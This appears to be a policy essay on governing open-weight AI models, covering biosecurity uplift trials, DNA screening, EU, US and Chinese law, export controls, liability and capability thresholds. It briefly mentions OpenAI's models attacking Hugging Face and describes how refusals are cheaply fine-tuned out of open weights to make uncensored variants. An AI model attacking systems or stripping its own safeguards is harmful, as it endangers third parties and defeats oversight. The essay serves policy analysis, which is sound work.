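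The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing the main sequence by about 1.3, with a 95 per cent range of 0.69 to 2.35. For the models of summer 2025, this range rules out anything close to the elevenfold rise that Righetti assumed for science and engineering graduates using a hypothetical future AI.

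AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a 2026 study with eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On their own, models have also outscored experts on many written tests. In April 2026 SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many older test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

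Few trials have tested open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) included a small trial in which novices made plans with either the company's first open-weight model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Reflection AI concluded that Beam gave no material extra help. However, a small trial could easily miss a difference, and nobody did any laboratory work. The comparison also measures only marginal risk, so Beam could help novices a great deal and still pass if Kimi K3 helped them about as much.

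Larger trials are slow. According to METR (2026), the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. It ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in biology, as they do in cyber skills, they were catching up with the tested models by then.

### Whether practical skill still holds attackers back

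Sceptics argue that making a pathogen is a craft, and that a model can explain a procedure but can't give someone manual skill or the judgement that comes from years of failed experiments. The trial results seem to support them, since about 94 per cent of all participants failed to finish the main sequence.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens that reading. It re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, whose first step, choosing materials, can be done entirely on a computer. The original count suggested that 56 people had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, which raises the success rate to as much as 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. The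 29 may also have been more able in other ways, so the rate for an average novice with a good plan could be lower. But the paper also reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, group practical skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and following a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions or diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives some reason for doubt, because most participants failed even with unlimited attempts. But its 39 four-hour sessions amount to about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend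 a year.

So skill is probably best treated as a delay that AI can shorten. Models already handle much of the planning, but it is less clear whether they can reliably guide someone through a failed experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks to test how well models interpret the messy results of routine work. Automation could also remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments. People still built the laboratory, stocked it and fixed its failures, and its demonstrations did not involve living cells. AutoDNA does not show that a novice could do dangerous work there, but companies that run automated laboratories for customers should start screening requests as DNA suppliers do.

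The next laboratory trial should use 2026 models, include open-weight ones with their refusals removed, and recruit some people with previous training. Righetti's figures suggest that science and engineering graduates, who have less to learn than complete beginners, would account for much of the added danger.

### What could be ready within months

If open-weight models lagged as far behind in biology as in cyber skills, they would have reached GPT-5.5's April 2026 level between August and November that year, about a year before the US screening policy takes full effect. Filtering dangerous biology out of training data could delay this, but only if every leading open-weight developer does it.

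The costs and times below are rough judgements for a country the size of the United States.

| Layer | Cost | Time to build | What could be ready within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Low for each order, plus public money for testing and enforcement | October 2027 for federally funded buyers; years worldwide | Updated software and customer checks at the main suppliers |
| Early detection | Tens of millions of dollars a year | One to three years | Untargeted sequencing at major airports and in large cities |
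| Respirators | About $600 million for 20 million workers | Months to a year | Most of the stock, if governments order before an outbreak |
| Portable air filters | About $1.2 billion for classrooms | Weeks to months | Hospitals, care homes and many schools |
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Uncertain at large scale | Several years | Trials in occupied buildings |
| Vaccines and new treatments | Billions of dollars | Years of preparation, then at least 100 days after an outbreak starts | Trial plans and stocks of existing antivirals |

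Respirators should come first among the physical measures, because they are cheap, work against unknown airborne pathogens and need no new science. Screening matters just as much in the short term, because it is the only one of these defences that can stop an attack before anyone is infected. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a combination of screening, closed weights and protection against jailbreaks to remove most of the extra risk from AI. An open release takes away the last two, so more would depend on screening.

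Some of the missing work is small, such as securing benchtop DNA machines. Monrad and colleagues consider this necessary to meet their 2030 targets, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on it full-time.

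## Whether law can reach open releases and keep pace with capability

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can make it run tests, wait or change its plans. After release, the government can fine the developer but cannot get the copies back. Özcan and colleagues argue that current governance frameworks are not equipped for this problem. Rules also have to take effect in time. The US policy on DNA screening takes 11 months to come fully into effect, while open-weight models match closed ones at hacking within four to seven months.

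### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones, except for the most capable models. A developer qualifies for the exemption by publishing the weights, with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open licence. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

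A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can try to show that a model above this threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is just as capable. The developer of any model classed as posing systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

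A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. It asks developers to use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how they will release the model. If applied strictly, the code would keep some open-weight models off the market, because no safeguard tested so far has stopped a skilled attacker with the right data. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out.

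Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would remove only the copies on sites that cooperate.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers who offer a model in the EU, including as a download. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a European company that builds the model into a product takes on the developer's duties. But the rules don't cover most people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so the makers of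 uncensored variants have no duties under these rules.

### How US policy changed

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time. It advised collecting evidence, comparing it with agreed signs of danger and keeping the ability to act later. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favourable to openness. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers and promised open models a supportive environment.

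Meanwhile, states began to regulate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must publish a report when they deploy such a model, and the largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but it can't stop a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks of this kind.

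These laws don't exempt open-weight models, but they are poorly suited to them. A developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and it can't see how people use downloaded copies. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. An open-weight model that helped thousands of criminals commit small frauds could do great damage without causing such an incident. A federal draft from June 2026 dropped the single-incident condition.

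### The July 2026 argument over Chinese models

In July 2026 some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes the idea as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. The industry's response included the open letter that Nvidia organised. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) compared the officials' arguments to those the government had used against TikTok. He also criticised Anthropic, which opposed a ban but wanted limits on distillation and chips, because he thought those limits would take away what makes open models good.

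In this debate, it was easy to confuse whether to ban open models by nationality with whether their developers should have safety duties at all. MacCarthy opposes a ban but thinks the industry "overshot its mark" if it wants open models to be exempt from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. That seems right. A model's Chinese origin matters for some threats, such as hidden backdoors, but has little to do with whether it could help an amateur make a virus.

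Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, argues that a ban on Chinese models could be only partly implemented. The U.S. government could forbid its agencies and contractors to use the models, and could stop American cloud companies from hosting them. The Commerce Department imposed a similar ban on sales of Kaspersky antivirus software in 2024. But Kaspersky's customers needed regular updates from Russia, while someone who has downloaded a Chinese model needs nothing more from China. A ban would therefore stop law-abiding companies from using the models, but not attackers who already have copies.

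Leading American developers want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that developers who use the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give companies an alternative to Chinese models. However, a schedule would put pressure on the evaluators, because failing a model would make its developer miss a publicly promised release date. The law would need to state that there is no penalty for missing a date if the model failed its evaluation.

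### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved from studying open models to proposing controls on all frontier models. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the June draft included cybersecurity studies focused on open-source models. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

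*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that existed by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would carry out the checks.
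- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards before deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

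Their comparison mentions no separate rules for open weights. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a model counts as "frontier" if training it took more than 10^26 operations, including any later "substantial modification" (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan). This definition applies whether or not the weights are open. It could cover a small company that heavily modifies a published frontier model, depending on what regulators count as substantial.

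The same legal powers would have different effects on open and closed models. Requiring approval before release suits open weights well, because that is the last point at which a refusal still works. An emergency order to halt a model could shut down a hosted service within hours, as happened to Fable 5 in June, or stop a planned publication, but it would not affect weights that are already public. A bill that treated open and closed models alike could therefore still fail to control open ones if it relied on emergency orders. None of the proposals will help much unless evaluators test modified versions of the weights.

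An approval requirement may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government censorship. American courts extended some protection to encryption source code in the 1990s, but people can't read weights as they can source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. When the Supreme Court reviewed film licensing in 1965, it required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Similar rules for model releases could give the regulator a fixed number of weeks to object and let a judge hear appeals.

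None of this is law, and bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Ending debate on a Senate bill usually takes 60 votes, so Republican support will still matter. Companies are also lobbying. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges a leaked draft bill from Anthropic weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

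### Chinese rules cover services more than weights

China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is responsible for the chatbot's content, and if the service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore cover DeepSeek's chatbot, but they were not designed to govern whether DeepSeek may post weights for people abroad to download.

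The government also publishes guidance on AI risks and how to manage them, called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version appeared in September 2024, the second a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2025 version warned that flaws in open-source models can spread to products built on them. This guidance doesn't give a regulator the power to stop a release, though Chinese companies have good reasons to follow it. Mainly, developers still decide whether to publish weights, under voluntary policies like DeepSeek's.

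### Export controls work before publication

A US export control can require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreigners. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied such a control to the weights of the most powerful closed models. Gomes notes that the control excluded weights that were already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control.

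The June 2026 order against Anthropic went further by treating a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether it is one. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The US government could regulate publication itself by requiring an export licence before an American company posts dangerous weights online. Since people in every country can download public weights, refusing the licence would amount to a ban on publishing them. An article in Just Security objects that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check their customers' identities, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. This is a strong objection to controlling all open models, but a much weaker one to controlling a model that has failed a worst-case test, since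 the aim is then to end open access. The licence requirement would not cover a Chinese model published from China.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds that US export controls on chips have limited Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from releasing competitive open-weight models, partly because developers reduced how much computing power they needed. Such controls can slow the development of new models but do not remove existing ones.

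**Rented computing** has only recently been regulated. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers divert them. The rule may delay training in China, but it won't stop an amateur in Europe or America from renting a few processors to run a model that is already public.

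### What platforms could be made to do

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should drop export controls that don't work and recognise that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. A sensible law would vary these firms' duties, because they do quite different jobs.

A law could require sites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, to remove a model that a regulator had found dangerous, keep it out of search results and warn people who had downloaded it. EU law already requires hosting companies to act on notices of illegal content, but another law would first have to make the weights illegal. Automatic matching by digital fingerprint would catch only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. People could also share the model directly with one another. Removal therefore helps most in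 the first hours after release, and against people who would not search for long.

Companies that run open models for customers know which model each customer is using. The law could require them to keep filters on for the most capable models, watch for serious misuse and check the identity of customers who want fewer restrictions. This would restore part of the control that a developer loses when it publishes the weights. It would work best for very large models, which few people own the hardware to run themselves, and would achieve little for models that fit on a home computer.

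Cloud companies may not know what runs on the machines they rent out. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them to monitor customers' AI development, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Monitoring large training runs is feasible because they need many machines for weeks. But somebody fine-tuning a model on one machine for an afternoon looks the same as thousands of ordinary customers, and a cloud company would have to inspect customers' private work to tell the difference. Requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent large clusters would be less intrusive and would still help investigators after an attack.

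### Liability and licences

SB 1047 would also have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even where no regulator has written a rule. It works better for closed models, because the developer controls the version people use. The developer of an open-weight model can argue that the damage came from someone who removed its safeguards. A court would then have to decide whether that removal was foreseeable, and it plainly is, given the thousands of uncensored variants online.

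Europe's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They also treat anyone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. An injured person may therefore be able to claim against an anonymous uploader with no money but not against the company that trained the model.

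Even a clear liability rule would deter too little if the possible damage exceeds what a developer owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion plans a release with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $10 million (1 per cent of $1 billion). If it expects to earn $50 million from the release, it will go ahead. Compulsory insurance would bring the company's cost closer to the expected damage, if any insurer were willing to price the risk. Foreign developers with no assets in the country may ignore a judgment.

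The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms is the part of one US blueprint that would attach consequences to breaching its other duties, and criticizes the blueprint for stating liability only as a principle. For open weights, a workable standard could be whether the developer ran a worst-case test and acted on the result. That would be easier to judge than whether the developer could have predicted a particular attack.

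Licences are the weakest tool, because malicious users can ignore them and normally only the rights holder can enforce them. Many developers, including DeepSeek, choose licences with almost no restrictions. Xu and colleagues found in May 2026 that models derived from other models often lose the original licence terms. Platforms could copy the terms to each derivative automatically, which would help honest companies know what they have agreed to.

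### An 18-month start and a five-month lag

Hashim and colleagues call time the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. Most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Suppose, very optimistically, that the president signs it on the day a closed model first shows a dangerous capability. If an open-weight model matches that capability five months later, the middle of the range for cyber skills, most of the Act would still be 13 months from taking effect.

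| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | A closed model shows the capability and the act becomes law |
| January 2027 | Emergency orders become available |
| 1 June 2027 | An open-weight model matches the capability |
| 1 July 2028 | Most of the act's duties begin |

Anyone could download a model with the capability for 13 months before most of the duties applied. With a lag of four or seven months, this gap would be 14 or 11 months. If Congress took another six months to pass the act, the gap would grow by six months. At the pace METR measured, the length of task that closed models can complete would double five times over the original 18 months, a 32-fold increase.

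The act could still help, because the start-up delay happens only once. From July 2028 the duties would apply to every new model, including ones more dangerous than any that exist today. After that, the regulator's speed in responding to new dangerous capabilities would matter more. If it needed three months to confirm a capability and two more to write a rule, it would use up the whole five-month lag. If Congress or the regulator had written the rule in advance, the regulator might need a month to confirm the capability and two weeks to give notice, leaving three and a half months.

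Some of the 18 months are hard to avoid. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release testing requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the testing agency keeps up with releases, so the agency needs staff and tools first. But developers could start simpler duties within weeks. They could tell the regulator before publishing a frontier model's weights, give evaluators a copy and hand over the results of a worst-case test. A short notice period would also let the regulator use its emergency power before publication, while that power is still effective.

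Governments can move faster than 18 months when they want to. The Commerce Department filed its rule on rented computing on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. FRONTIER went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it is too early to despair about legislation, and point to new Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. But fast executive action has drawbacks, as the order against Fable 5 showed, and a new administration can cancel an executive rule just as quickly.

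### Thresholds that go out of date

A law also has to specify which models it covers, and each way of doing so goes out of date differently.

**Training computation** is the easiest to measure. A developer knows it before training ends, and it is hard to dispute. But better methods achieve the same result with less. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Some models worth testing are already below it. OpenAI thought gpt-oss-120b needed a worst-case test, and training that model took 2.1 million processor-hours. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the American threshold.

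Spending thresholds have a similar weakness, because an open-weight developer that trained a very capable model cheaply would escape the closest scrutiny. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that FRONTIER's middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and its top tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Only companies in the top tier, about five, must have a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously.

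**Tested capability** is a more direct measure of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes government hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The levels are modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and agencies would publish them within six months. A cheap model with dangerous skills would face the same rules as an expensive one. But somebody has to test a model to know whether a rule applies, and a weak test can miss the danger. The law could use a low computing threshold to decide which models need testing, then base their safeguards on the results.

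**The best available model** can serve as a moving benchmark. DeepSeek's policy works this way, and so does one part of the EU's Code of Practice, which drops its security requirements for models less capable than one that anyone can download, since protecting their weights from theft would achieve little. The benchmark rises with every release, so it needs no amendment, but for the same reason it should not decide whether a model is safe to publish.

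Scheduled review catches problems nobody foresaw. SB 53 has a state agency recommend updates to its definitions every year, and China has revised its framework each September. But with open-weight models five months behind the leading models, two rounds of them could catch up between annual reviews. Yearly revision suits definitions and reporting forms but is too slow for a decision about a particular capability.

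Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports FRONTIER, thinks lawmakers should stop trying to write perfect rules and rely on a competitive market of independent verifiers (Capitol Releases). Verifiers could update their tests much faster than Congress updates a law, but they would compete for the developers' business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that direct government testing could be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. To cover open weights, however, the government would also have to test models from strong developers outside that group, many of them in China.

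### Measures agreed in advance

The NTIA advised collecting evidence first and acting later, but it did not specify the action. A law could specify the action in advance, along with the evidence that would trigger it. Lawmakers would then debate the measure before anyone knew which company it would affect, and the regulator would only have to confirm the facts. The measures below are suggestions.

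| Evidence | What starts automatically | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model completes the hardest simulated cyberattacks | Defenders get early access; developers give 60 days' notice before publishing weights with similar skills | After 60 days, unless serious flaws found with the model remain unfixed |
| A closed model gives novices substantial help towards making a pathogen | No open release at that level without a worst-case test; DNA suppliers retest their screening software within 30 days | When an independent body finds that defences have caught up |
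| A model already published turns out to be dangerous | Platforms stop distributing it, hosts add filters and agencies warn defenders | After 90 days, unless the regulator renews it |

The automatic measures have end dates because a false alarm could delay useful models. The evidence for a trigger also has to be produced quickly. The results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices came out about six months after it ended, so a trigger in biology would need a faster substitute, such as expert judgement of the model's plans. The measure would then be confirmed or cancelled after a larger trial. Developers might also avoid tests that could set off a trigger, so the law should let the regulator choose the tests and treat a refusal to test as a positive result.

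The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). One way to adapt is to give a regulator flexible powers, but the regulator would still have to decide what to do while the lag is running out, possibly under heavy lobbying. This approach would work better if some of the decisions were made beforehand.

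### What the United States and China could add together

American politicians often say that the United States should not regulate AI because China won't. Writers in Lawfare call this a fallacy, and China does have rules for AI services. An article in Just Security raises a concern more relevant to open weights, that ending American open-weight development would not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

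An example shows how much depends on China. Suppose a Chinese developer could publish a dangerous model on 1 January, the strongest American open-weight developer is three months behind (roughly the gap Raschka estimated in overall ability), and each government can impose a six-month wait.

| Who imposes the wait | When the public first gets the capability | Delay |
|---|---|---:|
| United States only | 1 January, from China | None |
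| China only | 1 April, from the United States | 3 months |
| Both | 1 July | 6 months |

On these assumptions, an American rule alone would not delay this model, though it would matter if an American developer took the lead. A Chinese rule alone would cause some delay, and the two rules together would cause twice as much. A third country with a developer close behind could shorten that joint delay.

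Agreements on weapons usually fail because compliance is hard to verify. Verification is partly easier for open weights, because each government can download the models that the other country's companies publish and run its own worst-case test. Neither government would need inspectors inside the other's laboratories to discover that a company had broken the agreement. The discovery would come too late to prevent the release, but a government that expected to be caught might control its companies more carefully. Governments could not check secret models this way.

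The American and Chinese governments could start with a limited agreement to warn each other when a closed model crosses a danger level in biology, use the same few tests before an open release, and name an official who answers urgent calls. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi telling a House hearing on China that any AI, American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it’s safe". The governments would find it hard to agree on what counts as safe for cyber skills, because both militaries want them. An engineered virus would threaten both populations, so biology is the better place to start.
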